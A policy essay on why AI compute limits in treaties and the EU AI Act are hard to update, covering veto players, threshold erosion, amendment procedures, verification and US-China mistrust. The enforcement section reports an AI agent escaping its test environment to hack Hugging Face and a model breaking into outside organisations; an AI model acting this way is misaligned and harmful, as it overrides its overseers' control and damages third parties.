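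In the example with three parties, erosion would weaken the rule without anyone voting for it. If the rule slipped from 4 to 3, the party that prefers 3 would have what it wants and could keep it by refusing to update the number. It would cooperate only once the rule fell below 3. If the rule fell to 2, that party would agree to raise it to anything below 4. A government that prefers weaker limits therefore has a reason to delay, even if it will eventually support a repair.

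Delay also increases the number of governments whose cooperation the treaty needs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would let anyone keep up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips without monitoring. Running at half speed, those chips would take about two years to reach the draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, then after 21 months the same chips could match today's 10²⁴ FLOP model in about a month. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes a slower rate of threefold a year, but adds that computing per dollar also grows about 1.3 times a year. It concludes that inspectors would have to monitor more compute over time, or a great deal from the start.

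A compute threshold that triggers legal duties, like the EU's, becomes too broad as training compute grows. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year and that the biggest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP covered one known model in early 2024 but about 30 by 2025. It now applies to models well behind the frontier, and it misses smaller ones that may be as capable as GPT-4.

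### Gains that training compute does not measure

Developers can also make models stronger without a larger pretraining run. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good answers. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, the gap between the two models is about as large as the gain from 80 times more training compute.

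Whether a cap would cover such gains depends on its wording. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* counts all training compute, including reinforcement learning, but not the compute a model uses after training to reason for longer before answering. Distillation is another gap, because a small model can learn from the answers of a larger one trained earlier. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their calculation for this reason. Because of these gaps, the draft would also restrict research on algorithms, though this is much harder to verify than a limit on chip use.

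Naval powers faced a similar problem. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the total tonnage of battleships but set no total for cruisers, only a maximum size of 10,000 tons each. The main navies then competed to build cruisers up to that size, until a new treaty limited cruiser numbers in 1930. Japan gave notice in 1934 to end the Washington treaty, which expired two years later.

Some developers have proposed limiting a model's results instead of its compute. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggests comparing developers by perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss. Developers would commit not to pass a common limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Such a limit would not weaken as pretraining algorithms improved, because better algorithms would lower a model's perplexity and bring it closer to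 the limit.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomes the idea but points out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. Lorica reports that a limit on pretraining would therefore encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning and give them time to find better training methods.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that developers could cheat on a perplexity limit. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues also think it plausible that later training alone could already turn today's pretrained models into an AI researcher better than any human. They still favour the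 proposal, partly because developers could amend the standard as its flaws appeared.

A voluntary standard is easier to amend than a binding treaty. Companies can revise the standard without waiting for legislatures, while each correction to the treaty would need the consent of its veto players.

A perplexity limit could also become harder to relax over time. Developers would keep finding better pretraining methods that they could not fully use, and Larsen and colleagues warn that a company could catch up very quickly once the limit was lifted or broken. The longer the limit lasted, the bigger that jump might be, so cautious governments would have more reason to veto any relaxation.

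### How fast can treaties be updated?

Tsebelis suggests that a political system that needs both stability and change can separate them. For example, the independent US central bank sets interest rates without needing the consent of the usual veto players. Many treaties similarly have one procedure for changing the main text and an easier one for technical limits and lists. The table shows how long some of these changes took after governments adopted them, and how far a compute threshold would have eroded in that time if the compute needed fell threefold or sixfold a year.

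| Procedure | Example | Time from adoption to effect | Erosion at 3-fold and 6-fold a year | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratified amendment | Kyoto Protocol's second round of targets, 2012 | 8 years | Over 7,000-fold at either rate | Just over a quarter of the parties, by not ratifying |
| Ratified amendment | Montreal Protocol, new chemicals, 1990 | 25 months | 10-fold and 44-fold | Enough parties that do not ratify |
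| Majority adjustment | Montreal Protocol, faster cuts, 1990 | 8 months | 2-fold and 3-fold | More than a third of those voting, or half of either the developing or the industrialised countries |
| Tacit acceptance | Ship security rules, 2002 | 18 months | 5-fold and 16-fold | More than a third of the parties, or those with half of world shipping tonnage |
| Change to a technical list | Chemical Weapons Convention, 2019 | 6 months | 2-fold and 3-fold | More than a third of those voting, if consensus fails |

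#### Ratified amendments

The Kyoto Protocol shows how ratification can delay new rules until they have almost expired. In December 2012 its parties adopted an amendment setting emission targets for 2013 to 2020. The amendment needed acceptance by three quarters of the parties and did not take effect until 31 December 2020, the last day of that period. Some governments had followed the targets anyway.

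Other treaties are even harder to amend. If the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty ever enters into force, a single vote against an amendment will defeat it.

#### Majority adjustments

The Montreal Protocol has a faster route for tightening controls on chemicals it already covers. Its parties try to agree by consensus, but a two-thirds majority that includes most developing and most industrialised countries can impose deeper cuts on all parties. These adjustments need no ratification. In practice the parties have settled them by consensus, which is probably easier to reach because a government that holds out knows the others could outvote it.

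The parties to the Montreal Protocol used both routes when they met in London in June 1990. The adjustment, which sped up cuts to chemicals already listed, took effect after eight months, while the amendment, which added new chemicals, took 25. For AI, lowering a compute threshold would resemble an adjustment, and covering the compute that models use after training would resemble an amendment. An AI treaty modelled on the Montreal Protocol could keep up with better algorithms more easily than with new ways of making models more capable.

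Finke points out that ozone depletion was slow and roughly linear, while AI development is fast and exponential. The parties to the Montreal Protocol have adjusted its limits every few years. At sixfold yearly progress, parties to an AI agreement would need to change a compute threshold every 15 months to keep it within a factor of ten of its original strictness.

#### Tacit acceptance

At the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, amendments to safety rules take effect on a set date unless enough governments object. The agency adopted this system because the 1960 version of its main safety convention required two thirds of the parties to accept an amendment explicitly, and none of the amendments from 1966 to 1973 ever took effect.

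Under tacit acceptance, the security rules adopted after the attacks of September 2001 applied to ships and ports within 19 months of their adoption. But the procedure doesn't help when too few governments support a rule. In October 2025, after the United States threatened to penalise countries that voted for a carbon price on shipping, members of the International Maritime Organization voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year.

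#### The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention has schedules of chemicals that governments must declare and open to inspection. In March 2018, attackers in England poisoned a former Russian spy with a Novichok nerve agent, a type missing from the schedules. That October, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these chemicals. Under a simplified procedure, such a change passes if the convention's Executive Council recommends it and no party objects within 90 days. This proposal went to the full conference of members instead.

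In November 2019 the conference adopted the change and a revised Russian proposal by consensus, and both took effect in June 2020. The whole process took 20 months from the first proposal, including six months for the last step. At sixfold yearly progress, a compute threshold would have eroded 19-fold over those 20 months.

#### Export controls since 2022

The 42 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, including Russia, decide by consensus which weapons and sensitive technologies to put on their export control lists. Members then put the lists into their own laws. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says adding a technology can take up to three years.

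Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made consensus harder in the Wassenaar Arrangement. The peace research institute SIPRI reported in its 2024 yearbook that Wassenaar and two other groups that include Russia had difficulty agreeing on new control categories and appointing chairs. They still made small updates to existing lists.

Other members worked around the problem. In early 2024 France and the United Kingdom introduced national controls on quantum computing and other advanced technologies. In May 2025 the EU's member states said that they had all committed, as members of Wassenaar, to control additional items. The European Commission (2025) explained that export control regimes had made few decisions because of Russia's behaviour. It added the items to the EU's binding list that September, and the change was published in November. In a later report, the Commission counted seven such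 updates between September 2021 and December 2025.

The 2026 update, which the EU published on 19 November according to AEB's *Check your material master*, again combined official decisions with extra commitments. It covers some advanced computing chips and equipment for making them, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). Countries can get around a veto this way because each controls its own exports and can refuse to sell chipmaking machines whether or not Russia agrees. A compute cap, however, would lose much of its purpose if China or the United States did not take part.

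#### Adding rules to a weapons treaty

The talks on autonomous weapons could add a new protocol to an existing treaty, but all of its nearly 130 parties must agree. At the review conference of November 2026, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Governments agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", so one government could weaken the mandate for talks before anyone had drafted a rule. Løvold thinks this wording leaves any binding protocol open to further delay at a later meeting.

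#### Would fewer vetoes be enough?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would let the parties change its thresholds after it took effect. Its council of two could meet and decide faster than 130 governments. But in the example, removing the party at 4 would make no difference, because the parties at 3 and 7 would still block every change to a rule that lies between 3 and 7.

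Majority voting would not help a council of two either, since a two-thirds majority of two members requires both. It could prevent lock-in only if the council had more members and the United States and China agreed in advance that the others could outvote them.

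## Has the EU been able to update its rules for AI models?

The EU's AI Act is a test of whether delegating technical details keeps rules current. Its drafters expected those details to become outdated, so they gave the European Commission powers to revise them without new legislation. Since the Act took effect in August 2024, the Commission has used some of these powers, but it has not changed the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP that negotiators chose in 2023. The EU did amend the Act itself in about eight months, although doing so requires far more consent.

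### Who has to agree to a change

Changing the text of the Act takes the same consent as passing it did, from the Commission, Parliament and the Council.

The compute threshold is easier to change. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary by delegated act, a measure the Commission can adopt on its own because a law authorises it to. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which restates the procedure, gives both institutions three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the change takes effect. Either can also revoke the Commission's power at any time.

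The main difference is that a law needs a majority to pass, whereas a delegated act takes effect unless a majority objects. Objecting takes at least 361 of Parliament's 720 members, or at least 20 of the 27 governments that together represent at least 65% of the EU's population. In 2023 France, Germany, Italy and Malta could have blocked the AI Act by abstaining. To block a delegated act, they would need 16 more governments to join them.

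Guidelines and the code of practice need even less agreement, because Parliament and the Council do not vote on them. The Commission can publish guidelines by itself to explain how it reads the law, though the EU's courts can reject its reading. Independent experts draft the code. After hearing from the AI Board, where the member states are represented, the Commission decides whether the code is adequate.

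### The code and the guidelines

Thirteen experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics and campaigners, according to Portugal Global's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. It went through three drafts and missed its target date of May 2025 (Paul, Weiss, *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, 2025). The Commission published it on 10 July, three weeks before the duties for model developers began to apply.

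The safety and security chapter, which covers only the strongest models, restored some of the outside checks that negotiators had dropped in 2023. Companies that sign it agree to let independent evaluators test these models, unless a model is as safe as one the company has already assessed or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. These exceptions are broad, but the code is still stricter than the law.

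Kroet (2025) reported 26 early signatories, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act, and no Chinese developer is on the list. A company that refuses to sign cannot veto the rules, because the Act still binds it.

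The guidelines followed on 18 July 2025. They require a developer contesting a "systemic risk" classification to base its case on what its model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). They also add a compute threshold that is not in the Act's articles. A model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP that can generate text, speech, images or video will normally count as a general-purpose model. The Commission set this threshold without any vote and left the better-known one unchanged.

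The code can also change without legislation. A taskforce of signatories, chaired by the Commission's AI Office, has discussed requiring developers to forecast when their future models will exceed the highest risk tier their existing models have reached (*Digital Watch's EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*). This requirement would apply only to companies that have signed the code.

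### Why the threshold has not moved

In January 2025 France asked the Commission to update the threshold by that August (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). By July Germany was pressing for a change too. Both governments wanted a higher threshold that would spare their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the code's safety chapter, also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief governments in September.

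In April 2026 the EU had still not committed to updating its compute threshold for AI models, although Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass it within months. The threshold appears unchanged, as the European Commission's *Article 51*, consolidated on 27 July 2026, still sets it at 10²⁵ FLOP.

There are reasons to raise the compute threshold, because training runs are growing, and to lower it, because algorithms are improving. The governments and companies that lobbied mostly wanted it raised. Some in industry asked for 10²⁶ FLOP, which would probably have released most of the 30 or so models above the existing threshold in 2025 from the heavier duties.

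This may explain the delay. Raising the threshold would free some companies from safety duties, and lowering it would defy the EU's two largest governments. The Commission could formally do either, since those governments lack the votes to object, but it depends on them for much else. Developers can also contest the classification of a single model, which makes changing the threshold somewhat less urgent. Delegation left the Commission as the only actor that must agree to a change, and it has preferred to wait.

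### The digital omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the "digital omnibus on AI", a package of amendments meant to simplify the Act. Its main purpose was to delay the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring or medical devices. Many of these rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow to meet them did not exist yet. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026, according to *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service.

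The Commission wanted the delay to depend on whether standards were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date for many of the rules. Governments complained that this approach lacked clear criteria and gave national authorities too little say, and even some supporters of a pause had doubts (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries question proposed approach for delaying AI Act’s key duties*). The Council's first compromise text replaced the Commission's discretion with fixed dates (MLex, *EU countries edge toward fixed AI Act legal deadlines*), and the final law kept fixed dates.

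Negotiators had expected a deal in late April 2026, but a dispute over products already covered by other safety laws delayed it (Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)). They reached it on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). The Council approved it on 29 June. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the rules it postponed would have applied.

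| What the omnibus changed | Effect |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act | Delayed 16 months, to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Delayed a year, to 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Mostly moved to separate product rules |
| Staff training in AI | Companies must support it but need not guarantee a level of knowledge |
| AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Banned from 2 December 2026 |
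| AI Office | New powers over applications that developers build on their own models, including inspections |

The approaching deadline helps to explain the speed. If the talks had failed, companies would have faced duties they had no agreed way to meet, so even legislators who disliked a delay had a reason to accept one. The original Act took 39 months from proposal to entry into force.

The ban on sexual images was a response to a scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot. The Commission began investigating X, the platform that hosts Grok, in January 2026, and the ban was law by July. Ordinary legislation can tighten rules quickly when a visible harm leads every veto player to want stricter ones. But the ban put little burden on European industry, and a stricter rule for general-purpose models would burden it more.

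The package satisfied few people outside the institutions. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reported that industry called the wider simplification drive too slow, while digital-rights groups said it went too far. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, called the package's changes more cosmetic than real and argued that the EU had mainly given itself more time.

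The omnibus barely changed the rules for general-purpose models. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) confirms that it did not suspend or defer them. The Commission had preferred to keep the threshold out of the simplification talks. Under one provision, however, the Commission can no longer make a code of practice binding by implementing act and instead publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate.

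### Enforcement begins

The duties for new models had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office can now demand documents, test models and order corrections. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU and fine a company just for refusing a request for information (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

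The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, links the requests to two incidents from the summer, in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations. The AI Office found that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient.

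Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these cases (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). One likely reason is that the incidents happened during testing, while the Act mainly regulates models that companies have put on the EU market. If there is a gap, the Commission cannot close it by delegated act, because Article 51 lets it change thresholds and benchmarks but not the law's scope. Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act again.

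Staffing may limit the office too. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. If the office struggles to investigate companies, it will also struggle to collect the evidence it needs to revise a threshold.

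### Speed and direction

| Route | Who must agree | Use by December 2026 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | The Commission | Published July 2025 | About 3 months from the start of consultation |
| Code of practice | Expert authors, then the Commission | Published July 2025 | About 9 months from the first meeting |
| Delegated act on the threshold | The Commission, unless a majority in Parliament or the Council objects | Apparently unused | 3 to 6 months for objections, after drafting |
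| Amending the Act | The Commission, Parliament and the Council | Digital omnibus | 8 months |

In principle, a delegated act could keep pace with AI fairly well. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, it would fall by a factor of 1.6 during a three-month objection period. But France asked for an update in January 2025, and almost none of the delay since then came from the procedure. Over that time, the compute needed would have fallen nearly 30-fold at the same rate, or about eightfold if it falls threefold a year.

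Legislators mostly loosened the Act by postponing duties, although they also added the new bans and strengthened the AI Office. The code made the model rules stricter for those who signed it. The threshold has not changed, but in effect it has become stricter for large models and looser for small, efficient ones. Nobody has yet tried the hardest case, which is using delegation to impose a stricter threshold on unwilling companies or governments.

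The EU's experience suggests that letting an expert body set an AI treaty's technical limits would remove vetoes but not ensure that the limits are updated. Article 51 requires an update "when necessary" but sets no deadline for deciding whether one is needed. If the treaty body had to decide by fixed dates whether to update the limits, it would at least have to justify keeping an old one.

### Does delegation weaken democratic control?

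Critics of delegation can point out that much of the EU's regime for AI models came about without a legislative vote. Voters do not elect the Commission's officials or the people who wrote the code, and companies that must follow the rules sit on the taskforce that discusses how to apply them. Parliament's power to object to a delegated act is also weaker than it looks, because members who abstain in effect support the Commission. In the omnibus vote, 231 members opposed the package or abstained, well short of the 361 needed to stop a delegated act.

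Defenders reply that legislators chose to delegate and can take the power back. A delegated act can change only non-essential parts of a law, and Parliament or the Council can revoke the Commission's authority without its consent. The omnibus showed that legislators can limit the Commission's power in practice, since governments refused to let it decide when the high-risk rules would start. A fixed number would not keep the decision with voters, because its effect changes as the technology does.

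The reply is convincing for the threshold, where legislators set the purpose and can reject the result. It is weaker for the guidelines and the code, which they can override only by passing a law. If the Commission does nothing, they cannot adopt a delegated act themselves, and only the Commission can propose an amendment to the Act. But when the omnibus came before them, Parliament and the Council could have tried to add a new threshold, as they did with the ban on sexual images, and they left the old one in place.

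## Are vetoes the main obstacle, or are mistrust and weak incentives?

The number of vetoes does not seem to be the main obstacle to limits on frontier AI. Only two governments have to agree in the talks between the United States and China, yet those talks have produced a dialogue and a plan for an incident channel, hardly more than summits with dozens of participants have. Domestic vetoes may play a part, since negotiators avoid texts that they expect legislators to reject, but no text has come close to a legislature yet. The two governments may not want a limit, or each may doubt that the other would keep to it. Other countries may prefer to benefit from a treaty without joining. Changing veto rules would do little about any of these problems.

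### Do the leading powers want a deal?

In March 2025, the policy researcher Anton Leicht argued in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that no large AI power had a real incentive to promote terms that the others could accept. The United States can regulate its own companies, which build most frontier models, without other countries' agreement. It mostly wants things from its allies that are unrelated to AI, such as military bases or manufacturing. A Chinese initiative would fail without American support, because countries that joined it would risk losing access to American chips and models. Middle powers have little to bargain with, and the leading AI powers might see any proposal from them as an attempt to catch up.

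Leicht argues, in effect, that the United States prefers the status quo to any alternative. If so, veto player theory correctly predicts deadlock but adds little, because the deadlock would remain even if every other veto player were removed.

A treaty could restrain Chinese developers, which an American law could not. How much that restraint matters to Washington depends on how dangerous it thinks Chinese models are. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent called some of them dangerous, but his remedy was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

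The United States and China agree more on narrower questions. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* notes that a Chinese standards framework and a bipartisan draft bill in Congress use roughly similar levels of compute to single out the most advanced systems. It suggests 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP as a workable international reference, and finds the strongest agreement on testing models before release. This overlap makes it easier to define what a treaty would cover, but does not show that either government would accept a limit on those models.

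### Would countries stay out and benefit anyway?

Countries that all want a treaty may still prefer to let others do the work, which economists call free-riding. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) models this problem for treaties that no outside authority can enforce. Such a treaty lasts only if each member does better by staying than by leaving.

Suppose ten identical countries share a pollution problem. Each unit that any country cuts is worth 1 to every country, and cutting *q* units costs the country that does it *q*²/2. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit, because a second would cost it more than it gained. Treaty members choose the cuts that are best for the group, so with *k* members, each cuts *k* units. The only punishment for leaving is that the remaining members cut less.

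| Members | Total units cut | Net value to each member | Net value to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | 81.5 |

A member of a treaty with *k* countries gains (*k* − 1)(*k* − 3)/2 by leaving, which is positive whenever *k* is greater than 3. The treaty therefore shrinks to three members. The total cut is then 16 units, compared with 10 without a treaty and 100 if all ten countries had joined. No country in this example has a veto, and all of them want the same thing.

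Sartzetakis and Diamantoudi (2002), in *Stable International Environmental Agreements*, solved the main model in this literature and found that stable treaties have two, three or four members whenever at least five countries share the problem. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* similarly concludes that a few countries can gain a lot by cooperating, as the four parties to the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty did, but that cooperation among many lasts only when there is little to gain from it.

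Spilker and Koubi point out that real treaties often have far more members. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban made staying out expensive, and the Kyoto Protocol set no emission targets for most of its members. Barrett's result is therefore a better guide to demanding treaties without penalties than to treaties in general.

Free-riding does not explain why the United States and China have no agreement. In the model, if only two countries share the problem, each gets 2 from a treaty and 1.5 without one, so neither gains by leaving. Free-riding is more likely among the other countries. They could gain more by staying out of an AI treaty than the model allows, because they would catch up with the leaders without limiting their own AI development. Their incentive to stay out would grow the longer a limit lasted.

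### How is mistrust different from disagreement?

Barrett's model assumes that everyone can see who has left the agreement. In the two-country example, suppose one government promises to cut 2 units but secretly cuts only 1. It gets 2.5 instead of the 2 it would get by keeping its promise, while the other government gets 1. A government that intends to comply should therefore sign only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to comply too.

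If two governments want exactly the same rule, the distance between their ideal points is zero, and veto player theory would predict an easy deal. They may still fail to make one if either doubts that the other will comply. Compromising on a milder rule can help when governments disagree about strictness, but it may not remove suspicion if nobody can check compliance. Inspections can reduce that mistrust, but they will not win over a government that would oppose the rule even if everyone obeyed it.

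One way to distinguish mistrust from weak incentives is to ask whether a government would accept a limit if it were certain that its rivals would keep to it. President Trump said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, which suggests that mistrust is part of the American objection. His opposition to any robust regulation suggests that mistrust is not the only reason.

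*What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang, 2026) found scepticism, but not outright rejection, among technology and policy specialists in China. Some doubted Dario Amodei's motives, and others doubted that his plan could work. The Chinese government did not respond officially when Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies said in June and July that safety might require slower development. It responded only in September, after Amodei combined the idea with tighter controls on chip sales to China, and it mostly criticised how he described China. That fits mistrust better than opposition to any limit, although the earlier statements also attracted less attention.

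Even perfect inspections would not remove some Chinese doubts about an agreement. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American columnist recalls mentioning Cold War nuclear coordination to a counterpart in Beijing, who replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." On that view, China might still lose even if its rival kept every promise.

Arms control offers some evidence that inspections matter. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had none, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme after joining it. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let inspectors watch the missiles being destroyed, and the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated 2,692 of them by 1991. Inspections under that treaty ended in 2001, and the United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile.

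### What could inspectors check?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* makes verification central because the United States and China do not trust each other. Most verification proposals start with chips. Governments would declare where they keep large numbers of them, and inspectors would visit to count them and look for signs of undeclared ones. Big data centres are hard to hide because they use a lot of electricity.

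Finding out what the chips are doing without seeing the model is harder, since a company may use the same machines for training one day and for answering customers the next. Researchers have proposed devices that would record a chip's activity, and ways to check part of a training run without copying the model. Better algorithms are the hardest to monitor, because a few people can develop them with modest equipment.

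In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer 2026), Scott Singer calls the science of verification "nascent" and says it is not yet clear what is technically possible. A year earlier, Leicht argued that researchers were making real progress on the technology, but not on persuading suspicious governments to trust it. Inspectors might need access to secrets that the leading powers were guarding ever more closely.

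Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) go further in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study from the London think tank Chatham House. They say that China cannot accept terms that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. If they are right, mistrust leads to a veto. Two governments could want the same cap but not trust each other to keep it without inspections, and one of them could prefer no cap to letting inspectors in.

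### Opposition on principle

McBride and Thierer (2025) argue in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, on the legal affairs site Lawfare, that the United States should discuss AI safety with other countries but reject binding limits. They oppose limits partly because they think AI will strengthen the country's economy, health care and defence, so a treaty that slowed American developers would give up a large advantage. They also worry that limits on models could restrict speech that the First Amendment protects, and ask who would decide what counts as "safe" or "fair".

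The rest of their case is about mistrust. They argue that countries cheat when their security is at stake and that agreements will never bind illiberal governments, so rivals would use American restraint to catch up with or overtake the United States. Nuclear inspectors can look for scarce materials, but AI inspectors would need deep access to models and data that nobody is likely to grant.

Better verification would answer much of the second argument but not the first. Someone who thinks American leadership in AI is good for the world would oppose even a treaty that China obeyed perfectly. As long as a president holds that view, the United States is an unwilling veto player, however good the inspections are.

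The argument from American interests has weakened since January 2025. McBride and Thierer relied on research suggesting that AI was unlikely to create new chemical, biological or nuclear threats. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, three of the companies whose lead they wanted to protect, called for slower development. The companies may have commercial reasons for this, and their rivals would have to slow down too. But it is harder to claim that a limit would only hurt American industry when much of that industry is asking for one. McBride and Thierer's doubts about a vague treaty on "aligned" AI remain reasonable, though they apply less to a numerical cap on training compute.

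### Can an agreement work without trust?

The easiest way around mistrust is to make only agreements that neither side could gain much by breaking. MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) proposes that the two governments exchange technical practices on shared risks such as cyberattacks, and leave arms control and chip exports out of the talks. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) also argues that the United States has a security interest in cooperating even if it neither trusts China nor slows down. Such cooperation could prevent some accidents, but it would not slow AI development.

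Shlomit Wagman, a former chair of the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, wants a stronger agreement. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that the U.S. and Chinese governments need to agree only on which catastrophes to avoid, such as losing control of systems that can copy themselves. They would then choose warning signs, such as a sharp rise in the amount of AI research that AI does by itself. If those signs appeared faster than safeguards improved, specified kinds of development would slow or stop.

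Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and asks only that cheating be too risky and expensive to be worthwhile. In the two-country example, if inspectors catch a country cheating and the treaty collapses at once, that country gets 1.5 instead of 2.5, so cheating is not worthwhile when the chance of detection exceeds one half. If the other country also imposes a penalty worth 1, a chance above one quarter is enough.

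However, the warning signs would need interpreting, and a government whose companies were ahead could dispute that a threshold had been reached. If both governments had to agree before anyone slowed down, either could veto a slowdown when it was most needed. Outsiders also cannot see how much of a company's research is done by its own models unless the company gives them access.

Wagman's model for penalties is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). In an earlier article, *The Pope and Anthropic agree* (2026), Wagman proposes that countries and companies that meet shared standards should gain market access, while those that do not should face rising costs. More than 120 countries have adopted the FATF's rules for cryptocurrency without a long ratification process. According to AML Intelligence, a trade publication on financial crime, the FATF decides by a form of consensus that does not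 require unanimity, so one reluctant member cannot easily block a decision.

Wagman says that the FATF changed behaviour on a large scale, while a commentary from the British think tank RUSI calls the existing compliance regime ineffective. The FATF's pressure also works best on countries that need foreign banks more than those banks need them, and the United States and China are much harder to shut out.

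*Treaty-Following AI* suggests building treaty commitments into AI systems themselves. States increasingly expect to use AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, for work such as intelligence analysis or cyber operations. A treaty-following agent would follow its government's instructions but refuse any that broke a particular treaty. If other governments could confirm this, they would need fewer intrusive inspections. The design would also address a new source of mistrust. An agent that is loyal but ignores the law might break a treaty without orders, and other governments could not tell whether someone had ordered it to.

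The proposal mostly shifts the problem of verification, because a rival would have to know that the agent followed treaties, that nobody had altered it, and that the government had no other agents. According to the article, attackers can also hijack agents, and developers cannot yet make them obey rules reliably. Treaty-following agents would be most useful for rules on how states use AI. They would help less with a cap on training, unless the agents that developers use to build new models also refused to take part in forbidden training runs.

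### What the theory treats as given

Most uses of veto player theory treat the players, their preferences and their willingness to veto as fixed, but all three can change during a negotiation.

#### Accidents and new evidence

Wilkinson and colleagues expect serious international rules on AI only after a crisis, which they say would "weaken vetoes". The Chernobyl reactor accident in April 1986 led governments to adopt conventions on early notification and mutual assistance within five months. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to new international standards for banks. Governments kept the power to refuse in both cases, but they came to expect worse consequences from refusing, so in the theory's terms their ideal points moved away from the status quo.

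After Chernobyl, governments agreed most quickly to warn their neighbours, and the United States and China have also started there. Binding rules on reactor safety took eight more years. Crises can also divide governments. Wilkinson and colleagues describe the response to COVID-19 as disjointed, and an accident involving a Chinese model might lead Washington to tighten its export controls before it discussed a treaty.

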